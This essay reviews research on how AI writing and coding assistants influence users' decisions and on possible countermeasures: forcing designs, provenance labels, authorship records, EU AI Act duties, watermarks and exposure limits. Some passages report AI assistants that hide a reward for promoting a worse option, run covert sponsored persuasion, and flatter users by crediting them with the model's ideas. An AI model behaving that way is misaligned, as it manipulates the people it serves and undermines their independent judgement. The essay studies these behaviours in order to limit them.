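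Users can easily misread what an off switch does because suggestions, personalisation and training often have separate controls. A programmer who opts out of training on GitHub keeps her code out of the training data but still gets Copilot's suggestions. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to offer a version of each recommender that does not profile the user, but that version still determines which products the user sees first.

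Turning off personalisation helps when personal data cause the problem. For example, the models that picked more expensive flights for wealthier users could not have done so as easily without those users' financial details. But turning off personalisation can't remove a bias that affects every user, such as the agent's usual choices in the analyst trial.

Changing the assistant's aim can do more than rejecting a draft, since one instruction affects everything the assistant writes afterwards. But this works only if the assistant's stated aim is its real one. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the assistant had a hidden reward for promoting a bad option, and a participant who asked it to put her budget first would not have removed that reward.

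### What has to happen first

Suppose a suggestion is about to lead some users away from what they would have chosen alone. To resist it deliberately, a user has to notice the influence, doubt the suggestion, have an alternative and accept the cost of acting on it. If 60% notice, half of those doubt, 70% of the doubters have an alternative and 80% of those take the trouble (invented figures), the share who override is

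0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 17%.

A reject button that took no effort to use would raise the last figure to 100%, but the total would still be only 21% because most people would have dropped out before they reached the button.

*Noticing* fails when the influence doesn't lie in any one suggestion. Requarth (2026) points out in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* that a writer can reject everything an assistant offers and still end up thinking about different questions. If the assistant criticises the second paragraph of her grant proposal, she starts to treat that paragraph as the problem, even if she dislikes the proposed fix. Knowing more about AI may not help. In a study he describes, people used ChatGPT to answer law school admission test questions, and those who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately.

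Doubt may fail to protect users because it never arises, or because it arises and changes little. In one case where it seldom arose, people with access to an AI almost stopped answering "I don't know" to questions about films. Requarth describes a 1997 experiment by B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass in which doubt changed little. A computer praised people as they played a guessing game, and some players knew that the praise had nothing to do with how well they played, but they still rated their own performance higher than people who received neutral feedback did. Warnings about biased autocomplete failed in the same way.

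The *alternative* may be missing because the assistant spoke first, as it usually did in the analyst trial. Even people who already have an alternative may abandon it, as analysts who had taken a side usually did when the agent disagreed. People may also lose the ability to come up with one. *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents* (Tamkin, 2024) proposes measuring how far people's skills decay when they use a writing or coding assistant, and whether institutions become locked in to particular tools. Skill decay and lock-in would both make it harder to take back control later. The paper does not report results.

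The effort of reviewing requests matters most when the assistant asks for approval again and again. Anthropic says that repeated prompts create friction and that users sometimes stop paying attention to them. The technology blogger mvidmar reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and attributes this to habit. The rate alone doesn't show that habit is the cause, because users who judged every request correctly would also approve 93% if 93% were harmless. According to the same post, an automated check that Anthropic developed lets through 17% of dangerous actions. If people approved dangerous requests as readily as safe ones, they would let through 93% of them. A company could measure the actual share by planting dangerous requests in a test and counting the approvals.

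Users also hand over more control as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They seem to watch for trouble instead of checking each step, which is a sensible way to catch a program that deletes the wrong file but a poor way to notice that the assistant favors one of two defensible methods, because neither method looks unusual.

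### Making people think before they see the answer

A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that makes people think when they make a decision. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic pauses for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment that predates today's chatbots.

Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people got no AI, and others saw its suggestion and an explanation at once, in some cases with a note when the AI was unsure. The remaining participants used one of three forcing designs:

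- they recorded their own answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise;
- they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion;
- they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Each participant tried two designs, some of which the paper does not report. The table combines the three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from one another.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
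|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who got the right answer despite bad advice. But people still did worse when given bad advice than they would have alone, and the designs didn't improve accuracy over all meals.

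Those two results imply that people with a forcing design did worse when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a person's overall accuracy is 0.75 times her accuracy when it was right plus 0.25 times her accuracy when it was wrong. Solving for accuracy when the AI was right gives about 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once and 67% for those with a forcing design. Forcing people to think seems to have lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the advice was good and raised it by 19 when it was bad. This is a rough calculation from adjusted averages, and the 5-point drop could be chance.

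If the same figures held for an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%. Friction is therefore most useful when the assistant often makes mistakes, or when its rare mistakes do far more harm than its successes do good.

A 30-second wait also adds a lot of time to short tasks. The study's 26 questions took 15 minutes on average, or about 35 seconds each. If users must record an answer first, they need time to work it out, which may be seconds for a meal and hours for a statistical analysis.

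Buçinca and colleagues also compared the effect on people with high and low *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing designs raised the share who found the right ingredient by about the same amount in both groups, from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy effort and from 9% to 26% among the others. On the harder task of also choosing the best replacement, the first group improved from 2% to 11%, while the second improved from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Forcing designs may therefore be less helpful to people who are less inclined to check the AI's suggestions.

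### Tests with language models

A letter or a plan can be wrong in many ways, whereas the question of which ingredient in a meal has the most carbohydrates has one answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forced reflection on letters, plans and similar work. In sessions of about an hour, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five writing tasks. The researchers had planted errors in the material for three of the tasks.

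One group reviewed the AI's work without further help. Another answered short quizzes about the assumptions behind steps of the plan. A third chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed. The last group did both exercises. Before and after this stage, everyone rated how ready the AI's work was, so they had already seen the draft when they reflected on it.

The assumptions quiz reduced overreliance only in comparison with the "what if" exercise, after which people accepted flawed work most often. Neither exercise differed significantly from no exercise, although the abstract describes the quiz as the most effective at reducing overreliance. The quiz had the best raw average, but it ranked worst after Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for the tasks and for differences between participants. After this adjustment, the quiz was associated with lower odds of judging the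 AI's work correctly than no exercise (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). If 60% of judgements without an exercise were correct (an invented figure), that ratio would mean about 40% with the quiz. The study has therefore not yet shown that the quiz works.

Here too, people's impressions were a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not make them significantly more accurate. No exercise significantly raised the overall workload they reported. The researchers also interviewed 12 other people who had tried each version. Six preferred the assumptions quiz and four preferred "what if". One complained that the "what if" questions "interrupted my thought process".

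The experiment did not replicate Buçinca and colleagues' finding about who benefits. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were less accurate, whichever exercise they did. This result is hard to explain and may not hold in another sample.

There is less evidence on having users record their own answer before they see a language model's. Ghosh and colleagues describe research by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which people learning to program had to explain their reasoning before they received AI-written code. This requirement kept them engaged and prevented passive copying. Students have a reason to do this work because they are there to learn, but a professional with a deadline may type anything that unlocks the code.

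Other experiments show that recording an answer before consulting an AI does not always prevent its influence. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, participants rated their options before they talked to the assistant, but many still switched to a worse option. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, writers wrote their own paragraphs before they saw the AI's, but many still preferred the AI's text. Neither experiment included people who skipped the first step, so recording an answer may still have reduced the influence somewhat.

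Writing down an answer before seeing the assistant's draft has another benefit, even if it does not protect the user. If the nurse writes down $80,000 first and then sends $76,000, she and anyone who studies the assistant can see that she lowered her figure. An ordinary log would show only that she sent more than the assistant suggested.

### Two proposals for judgement calls

Herdağdelen and colleagues note that most research on overreliance assumes there is a right answer. When both options are defensible, as in their trial, a safeguard works if it lowers the flip rate.

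Since the trial, one proposal has been for the agent to give the best case for both options, and another has been for it to ask for the user's view before stating its own. The trial tested neither, since every agent argued for one side and the researchers did not assign anyone to state a view first. The closest test of asking first is Buçinca and colleagues' design with the meals, which used a simulated AI. The closest approach to arguing both sides is to explain why the AI chose one option over a plausible alternative. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which such explanations reduced overreliance, but the explanations still support the AI's choice.

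Presenting both sides would address the problem that analysts often heard only one. But an agent can argue for both options and still make one case longer or clearer, or present it first. It can also describe one option flatly, as the chatbots in the book experiment did with unsponsored books. The maker could put the options in random order and have independent readers rate the two cases without knowing which the agent prefers. If the readers consistently found one more convincing for reasons unrelated to the data, the presentation would still be biased. An agent that presents two options may also leave out a third.

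Asking users for their view first gives them a chance to form one, but many of the analysts had none. A user who guesses and then hears the agent agree may become attached to the guess, and analysts rarely changed their minds when the agent agreed with them. An agent that knows the user's view can also flatter her or choose the arguments most likely to persuade her. The software could reduce this risk by saving the agent's recommendation before asking for the user's, then showing the two side by side.

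Testing either proposal would be fairly simple. Researchers could keep the coin flips and randomly give some analysts an agent that asks first or argues both sides. With 50 people and 200 decisions in each group, the standard error of the difference between two flip rates would be about 8 percentage points. A fall from 72 points to 50 would be nearly three times that, so the trial would probably detect it. It could easily miss a fall to 60. It would need more people still, because one person's four decisions are not fully independent. (An agent that argues both sides would still need an assigned favourite, or there would be no lean to measure.)

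### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

European law makes override a duty for some systems. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
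- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

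High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first covers sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit, policing, migration and the courts. A system in these areas is exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human decision, but a system that profiles people is never exempt. The second covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

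If the hospital used software to rank applicants, that software would normally be high-risk, but the power to override it would belong to the hospital's recruiter, not the nurse. The assistant that drafts her letter would not be high-risk merely because the letter is about a job. Article 14 does not cover most email assistants, chatbots and coding agents when people use them for ordinary work, so it does little to limit most of the effects measured in these experiments.

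Even where Article 14 applies, awareness of automation bias is probably a weak protection, as the failed warnings suggest, and the article sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. A hospital could test its recruiters by adding some deliberately bad rankings to practice cases and counting how many they reject. The count would be better evidence of how well its oversight works than a certificate of course attendance.

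### Will people switch the friction off?

One objection to all these designs is that people want an assistant to save them work, and if it quizzes them or makes them wait, they will turn the feature off or find another assistant. There is evidence for this. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the people who did best when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less. People who used Arnold and colleagues' keyboards overwhelmingly preferred constant suggestions. The growing share of Claude Code sessions without approval prompts is further evidence.

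But users' dislike of a feature does not prove that it makes an assistant worse, just as their high ratings did not prove that Claude's advice was good for them. theslowai, a newsletter on Substack, argues that such ratings put a user's short-term preference in place of her long-term interests. A company that judged friction by satisfaction alone would remove it even if it worked.

The objection is strongest against friction on every suggestion. An assistant can instead ask for judgement less often and about larger matters. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent presents its whole plan, and the user can edit it before anything happens. Anthropic says users most want to exercise judgement on overall strategy. This replaces dozens of prompts with one review, but the review can fail too. Only four of Ghosh and colleagues' 12 interviewees read the plan before the draft, and the planted errors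 show how easily people accept a flawed plan that reads well.

Another response is to interrupt people only when their answer could change the conclusion. Coding agents can often run a second analysis with little extra time or computing. In the invented example of the farms, the agent could calculate the programme's effect on both yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost. If both met the cooperative's threshold, it would report both and carry on. If only one did, it would stop and ask the analyst which measure fits the cooperative's aims, and why. She would then face one hard question that can't be settled from the data, instead of twenty easy ones.

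Some questions also improve the assistant's work. Before drafting the nurse's letter, it could ask whether she wants the job and what salary she hopes for. She could answer in a few seconds, and the first draft would then be based on her figure of $80,000.

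## Do provenance labels reduce the influence?

The nurse needs a reason to doubt a suggestion before she overrides it, and a provenance label could give her that reason. If her assistant's draft came with the note "A recruitment firm pays us for accepted offers", she might hesitate to write that she is delighted. She would learn nothing new from the note "Written by AI", since she asked an AI to write the letter.

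Labels are for both the user, who is deciding whether to accept a suggestion, and anyone who examines the text later, such as the hospital's recruiter or an auditor checking the assistant for bias. They can carry at least five kinds of information, and the table gives an invented label of each kind for the nurse's letter.

| Label | Use to the nurse as she writes | Use to a later reader or auditor |
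|---|---|---|
| "AI wrote this" | Very little | The recruiter learns that the wording may not be hers |
| "$73,000 comes from a regional pay survey" | She can check whether the survey covers jobs like hers | An auditor can check that the survey gives this figure |
| "Suggested because you accepted your last two offers" | She can tell the assistant that this offer is different | An auditor can see which personal data the assistant used |
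| "A recruitment firm paid for this suggestion" | She can look for other jobs before she replies | An auditor can compare drafts with and without the payment |
| "13 of these 14 words came from the assistant" | She can see how little she has changed | The recruiter can see which word she changed |

Labels that explain why an assistant made a suggestion are the hardest to get right, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it generated the suggestion. A company can more reliably report facts from its own records, such as which emails the assistant read and whether a sponsor had paid.

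### Does an "AI-generated" label make a message less persuasive?

Most experiments have tested the label "AI wrote this" on people reading finished messages. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

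The messages moved people's support by 9.74 points on average. Adding an AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) and by −1.04 points compared with a human label (−2.89 to 0.80). Neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the messages were or whether they would share them. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief does not explain these results.

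The comparison with unlabelled messages matters most for a labelling law, because human-written text would normally have no label. The confidence interval extends to a 1.73-point reduction in the persuasive effect from an AI label, or about 18% of the average effect. A large reduction is therefore unlikely, but the experiment can't rule out a small one. Older participants, however, responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

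The AI-labelled messages may have been more persuasive because the label called the AI an expert and because the messages relied on evidence and expert endorsements, which readers can find convincing whoever presents them. An AI label might do more to weaken an argument that begins "As a mother of two", because it would show that the experience was invented.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes mixed results. In one study, people judged arguments less persuasive when the label said they came from an AI rather than a human, especially if the human was supposedly an expert. In another, learning that an AI had written some advice made people see its source as less competent but did not change their opinion of the advice or their intention to use it.

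Some of this disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. A reader can call an argument weak and still change her mind because of it. Gallegos and colleagues asked about support before and after the message because earlier work had found that people's ratings of political messages did not necessarily match the messages' effect on opinions.

Labels can also reduce trust where it is deserved. Gallegos and colleagues cite research by Altay and Gilardi in which people distrusted headlines with an AI label even when the headlines were true or written by a person. Readers assumed AI had done all the work. A writer who used AI only to correct her grammar could therefore lose credibility if the label doesn't distinguish her from someone who generated the whole text.

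These experiments concern other people's messages, whereas an assistant's user reads suggestions for her own messages. The closest evidence on the user's situation is that warning writers about biased completions did not reduce the shift in their opinions. In both situations, a person can know that an AI produced an argument without knowing what is wrong with it.

### Labels that name a sponsor

A payment is a better reason to doubt a suggestion, because it gives the assistant's maker a motive to leave things out. But in the sponsored-book study, "Sponsored" labels and a warning made no significant difference to people's choices.

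*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared chatbots whose answers contained no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled advertisements. The 179 participants had difficulty noticing the advertisements and rated the answers with unlabelled ones more highly. Once they knew about the advertisements, they considered them manipulative and intrusive. However, these are opinions about the chatbot, and someone may resent an advertisement but still buy the product.

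A label beside a sponsored product may also be in the wrong place, because it gives shoppers no reason to distrust unflattering descriptions of the alternatives, which were the main tactic in the book study. The assistant could instead run the request again without the sponsor's instructions and show shoppers what it would have recommended, giving them an alternative to consider as well as a reason for doubt. Researchers could test this by randomly showing some shoppers the second recommendation and others only the usual label.

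### Why people forget whose idea it was

Some disclosure rules rely on writers to report how they used AI. The Anthropic trial suggests that these reports would be incomplete, since 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent. Some analysts may have seen no reason to mention it, and others may have lost track of where the arguments came from.

In *Source Monitoring* (1993), Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay argued that people infer the source of a memory from what they remember, because the memory does not come with a record of its source. Someone concludes that an idea came from outside if she recalls a voice or a page, and that it was hers if she recalls working it out. Editing a suggestion takes mental work, so an edited suggestion may later feel like the user's own idea.

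Louisa-Jayne Stark and Timothy Perfect tested how improving an idea affects people's memory of whose it was in *Elaboration Inflation* (2006). People took turns thinking of new uses for everyday objects, then tried to improve some of the ideas. When they later recalled their own ideas, they were more likely to claim someone else's if they had worked on improving it. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed similarly reworked an assistant's ideas by putting them into their own words and adding examples from their lives.

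*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with chatbots. 184 people came up with ideas and developed them, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, they were less likely to identify the source correctly if AI had been involved. Their memory was worst when the AI had supplied only the idea or only its development.

Assistants may add to the confusion by giving users credit for the model's own thinking. Tuor (2026), in *Dead Cognitions*, calls this *attribution laundering*. Suppose a user asks a question that mixes up two issues. The assistant could tell her so and separate them, or it could begin "You're touching on a really important tension here" and present the distinction as if she had been about to make it. Tuor expects that people who rate answers would nearly always prefer the flattering version. Training on their ratings would then encourage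 it, and users would become worse at judging what they had contributed.

Tuor wrote the essay with Claude and reports no experiment. The research it cites on flattery and overconfidence supports parts of the argument but does not measure whether users take credit for a model's ideas. Teachers also use phrases that credit the other person to encourage students, and sometimes the user really did have the beginning of the idea. Researchers could test the claim by keeping an assistant's ideas the same and varying only whether it credits the user. A week later, they could ask users which ideas had been their own and compare the answers with the conversation log.

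The essay also shows how difficult it is to label ideas afterwards. Tuor's ideas appear in green, Claude's in blue, and shared or uncertain ones in black. Claude chose the initial colours, and the published prompts show that it failed to credit Tuor with the idea of colour-coding the essay and wrongly credited him with spotting a gap in the literature that Claude had found. Even after the corrections, Tuor was unsure how to separate his ideas from Claude's.

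### How an authorship record works

An *authorship record* avoids some of these problems by logging the process as it happens. The usual steps are as follows:

1. The software logs what the user types, pastes, accepts and deletes.
2. It links each passage from the assistant to the prompt or suggestion it came from.
3. When the user edits a passage, it updates the record of who wrote which words.
4. It displays the result as coloured text, percentages or a timeline, which the user may be able to export.

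*The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) describes a research tool of this kind, built around GPT-4. HaLLMark saves every prompt and reply, and sorts the prompts into requests for new text and requests for edits. Text that the writer pastes from a reply into her document turns orange. If she rewrites part of it, that part loses its colour and counts as hers. She can also mark passages in green if she thinks the AI influenced them, and can remove any mark. A chart shows how much of the text came from each source, and a timeline shows when she was writing and when she was prompting.

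The researchers tested HaLLMark with 13 published creative writers. Each spent 20 minutes on a story with HaLLMark and 20 minutes on another with an ordinary chat window beside a text editor. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

| | Ordinary chat window | HaLLMark |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the story copied from the AI | 13.7% | 3.5% |
| Prompts asking for new content | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Comfort with publishing the story under one's own name | 3.4 | 4.9 |
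| Usefulness for telling others how one used AI | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Usefulness for following a policy on AI | 2.8 | 6.0 |

The writers kept much less of the AI's text when they could see how much they had used, but they asked for new content about as often. One said that the display "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine". The display may therefore have changed the stories' wording more than it reduced the AI's influence on their ideas. The writers had read a policy on AI-assisted writing before the sessions, which may have made them more careful. There were only 13 writers, too few for a precise estimate.

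Grammarly, a writing software company, offers a tool called Authorship for word processors such as Google Docs. It records which text was typed, pasted or generated by AI, and can replay how a document developed.

### What the record misses

In the nurse's letter, HaLLMark would mark 13 words as the AI's and the figure of $76,000 as hers. But the figure shows the assistant's influence most clearly, since she had meant to ask for $80,000. If she had retyped the letter in her own words, HaLLMark would have shown no AI text.

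A record can also make the AI's contribution look too large. If the nurse listed five points and asked the assistant to turn them into a letter, the assistant would have written nearly all the words, although every idea was hers. The percentage of words the AI wrote is therefore a poor measure of who did the thinking.

Hoque and colleagues tried to detect AI-influenced text automatically, partly by measuring its overlap with the AI's replies, but the methods were not reliable enough, so they left writers to mark it themselves. Writers may not remember which text the AI influenced, and they may also have a reason not to mark all of it. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, had proposed limiting AI-generated text to 5% of a work without explaining how to measure this. A writer who exceeded the limit could reword the AI's sentences until the percentage fell, while still using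 all of its ideas.

A writer can also avoid leaving a trace by reading suggestions on her phone and typing them into the document. Steady typing without pauses might look suspicious, but someone copying out her own handwritten notes would type the same way.

A more complete record reveals more about the writer. A log of every keystroke would include the sentences she deleted, the hours she worked and the times she stopped. If the nurse had typed $80,000 and then lowered it, a recruiter who saw the log would learn how much she had wanted to ask for.

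Some of HaLLMark's users worried about how others would judge them. One expected readers to pick their writing apart, and another did not want to share a percentage because people might reduce the work to a single number. Hoque and colleagues also warn that publishers could use such tools for surveillance, and mention similar criticism of Turnitin, a tool schools use to check students' work.

Writers could keep the full log private and share only a summary, but then a publisher would have to trust the summary. HaLLMark lets writers change the marks because its designers meant it to help writers follow policies, not to enforce them. A record meant as evidence would need to prevent such changes, which would give writers less control over their drafts.

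### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a chatbot to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Under the same article, the maker of a system that generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can read, and provide a way to detect the mark. Organisations that use AI professionally must visibly label deepfakes and certain published texts on matters of public interest.

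These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but generative systems on the market before then have until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the details, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Fines can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

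A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to comply. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) describes separate sections for companies that provide generative systems and organisations that use them. The Commission judged the code adequate on 8 July 2026, but signing it does not conclusively prove compliance, according to Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content*. National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* reports that the code sets a deadline of 2 February 2027 for different companies' marking and detection systems to work together.

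Article 50 covers few of the short suggestions that appear while people write. The guidelines list text and code completion among the systems whose users do not have to be told they are dealing with AI. They also waive machine-readable marking for source code, very short outputs such as single words, and light corrections of grammar or style. The marking duty does apply to rewriting that changes the style, structure and meaning of a text, even if a person wrote the original.

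A fully drafted letter therefore seems to need a machine-readable mark. It is less clear whether a sentence-long completion needs one. It adds new content, so the exemption for light editing probably doesn't cover it, but the guidelines don't specify how long a "very short" output can be.

Marking a single sentence is also technically difficult. Plain text loses its attached data when someone copies it into another program, so the mark has to be in the choice of words. A common type of *watermark* uses a secret rule to divide the vocabulary in half before each word, and makes the model favour one half. A detector that knows the rule then counts the favoured words.

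Suppose 70% of the words in marked text come from the favoured half, compared with 50% in other text (invented figures). A marked 24-word completion, the length in the experiment on school testing, would contain about 17 favoured words. But about 3% of unmarked sentences of that length would contain at least 17, so checking a million of them would produce some 32,000 false alarms. A marked 200-word letter would contain about 140 favoured words, and fewer than one in 100 million unmarked letters of that length would contain that many. Any editing by the user would weaken the watermark.

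A recruiter also won't see a machine-readable mark without checking for it. If the nurse let an agent answer her email by itself, the guidelines would require it to disclose that it was an AI acting on her behalf. If she read the draft and sent it herself, the hospital would receive no such notice. The duty to label published texts would not apply either, because her letter is private correspondence.

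Even a published text may not need a visible label if a human has reviewed it. A newspaper can publish an AI-written article about a town council without a label if an editor has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The review must at least include fact-checking, not just a quick look at the grammar. But fact-checking is better at catching false statements than one-sided selections of true ones, and the writing assistants in the experiments often influenced people through such selections.

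Article 50 does not require the maker of an assistant to record which words a user accepted or to disclose who paid for a suggestion. The European Commission confirms that providers need not keep a full history of a text's origin and changes, and National Law Review reports that the code makes provenance information optional. Under other EU laws, online platforms must explain the main factors that determine their recommendations, and businesses may not mislead consumers by leaving out the main characteristics of a product or service. If a recruitment firm secretly paid for the nurse's draft, these consumer rules might help her more than a label saying AI wrote it.

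## Does showing fewer suggestions help?

A labeled suggestion stays on the screen, where it can still influence the user. Limits on exposure remove some suggestions or vary them. The table shows how each limit would have changed what the nurse saw when the hospital's offer arrived.

| Limit | What the nurse sees |
|---|---|
| Cap per session | Drafts for her first ten emails of the day, then none |
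| Confidence threshold | A draft only when the model is fairly sure what she will write |
| Display on request | No draft until she presses a button |
| Delay | No draft until she has typed a few points of her own |
| Topic exclusion | A draft with a blank where the salary goes |
| Varied order or content | Sometimes a drafted acceptance, sometimes a drafted request for more time |

A cap treats all suggestions alike, although a few may have most of the influence. In the farm example, advice on which measure to use could decide the recommendation. Excluding a topic can also leave influence in place. The nurse would probably fill the blank with $80,000, but the rest of the letter would still accept the job. Showing suggestions on request lowers exposure only if people don't ask for them. In one of the film experiments, people asked for the AI's advice on most of the questions.

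### What a lower exposure rate can achieve

Suppose people choose an option half the time when they are unaided and 86% of the time when an assistant suggests it. (The 86% comes from the Anthropic trial, so it may be too high for an ordinary assistant.) If *u* is the unaided share, *s* the share with a suggestion and *e* the exposure rate, the overall share is

*u* + *e*(*s* − *u*).

Showing the suggestion on a quarter of occasions gives

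0.5 + 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.59, or 59%.

The limit cuts the assistant's effect from 36 percentage points to 9, but it also removes three quarters of the help.

The formula may understate the effect because it assumes that a suggestion influences only the occasion on which it appears. A user who saw a suggestion on Monday may remember it on Tuesday, and writers' opinions shifted even when they accepted nothing. If this carry-over raised the share on unaided occasions from 50% to 60% (an invented figure), the overall share would be

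0.25 × 0.86 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 66.5%.

The effect would then be 16.5 points, nearly twice the simple estimate.

The formula may also overstate the effect, particularly when suggestions are shown only on request, because people may ask for help mainly with the choices that matter most to them and think harder about the answer. If they chose the suggested option only 70% of the time on those occasions, the overall share would be 55%. But counting occasions gives equal weight to a job offer and a lunch invitation, so an assistant that influenced fewer choices could still do more harm if those choices were the important ones.

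A lower exposure rate may protect a group's variety better than it protects any one person's choice. In the earlier example with ten equally popular answers, the chance that two people gave the same answer rose from 10% to about 33% when half of them accepted the assistant's favourite. If the assistant showed its favourite to a random quarter of people and half of those accepted it, the favourite's share would be about 21% and each other answer's about 9%. The chance of a match would be

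0.2125² + 9 × 0.0875² ≈ 11%.

Cutting exposure to a quarter cuts the extra matches to a sixteenth, because the assistant adds a match only when it influences both people. This holds only if the people who see the suggestion are chosen at random.

Researchers have tested whether delays and the number of AI examples affect the variety of ideas. The tests of when to show programmers a suggestion mainly measured acceptance, engagement and time. None of the experiments on limits described here measured whether the limits changed people's beliefs.

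### Thresholds keep the most predictable suggestions

A code suggestion costs time to read even if the programmer rejects it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out when it is worth showing. Suppose reading the suggestion takes time *V*, writing the code by hand takes *W*, and correcting an accepted suggestion takes *E*. If the programmer accepts with probability *p*, and we ignore any wait for the suggestion to appear, showing it saves time on average only if

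*p* > *V* / (*W* − *E*).

With 5 seconds to read, 30 to write and 10 to correct (invented figures), the assistant should show nothing unless *p* is above 25%.

The researchers trained a model to predict whether programmers would accept a suggestion, using the records of 535 programmers at Microsoft who had seen about 169,000 suggestions from GitHub Copilot. They then checked which suggestions the model would have hidden. At one setting it would have hidden 25.3% of them, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. At a stricter setting it would have hidden 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%.

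This is a good result for saving time but a poor one for limiting influence. Programmers in the test data accepted 22.5% of suggestions. The stricter setting would have hidden accepted suggestions amounting to 0.529 × 0.087 ≈ 4.6% of everything shown, which is about a fifth of those that programmers accepted. Exposure would therefore have fallen by more than half, but acceptances by only about 20%. The acceptance rate would have risen to about 38% on these figures. (The paper gives 45.6% and calls it a probable overestimate.)

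A confidence threshold also favours conventional answers. If most people accept job offers, the model will give a high probability to an acceptance and a lower one to a request for help with moving house, so the nurse would see only the first suggestion. In the caption experiment by Arnold and colleagues, people used fewer unpredictable words when they saw constant suggestions. Showing only high-confidence suggestions preserved few of those words and made no clear difference to typing speed.

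Thresholds can still limit the average effect of suggestions. If 95% of people would have written the suggested words anyway, the suggestion can change at most 5% of the results. But that effect falls entirely on people who would have written something unusual. Everyone in the same situation also tends to get the same suggestion, so a threshold doesn't preserve variety as well as random exposure does.

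Choosing suggestions by their chance of acceptance can also make them shorter. Mozannar and colleagues used a model that predicts acceptance to choose how much of the correct solution to show for each of 164 programming problems. When the program already contained at least one line of the solution, the model often scored a small fragment highest. In one such test, the fragment came from the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems, and for at least 40 it was just the first word or symbol. A programmer can safely accept the word "return" without agreeing to anything that follows. A company that maximised acceptance might therefore show many small suggestions, so a cap would have to limit the number of words as well as the number of suggestions.

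Having programmers request suggestions has drawbacks too. Mozannar and colleagues point out that programmers would need to know what the assistant does well, and that stopping to ask can break their concentration. They recommend hiding unpromising suggestions but keeping a keyboard shortcut that reveals them.

### When the help arrives

Whether someone accepts a suggestion depends partly on what she is doing at the time. Using data from 21 programmers, Mozannar and colleagues predicted acceptance correctly 62% of the time from the software's records alone, and 84% of the time when they also knew what the programmer had been doing.

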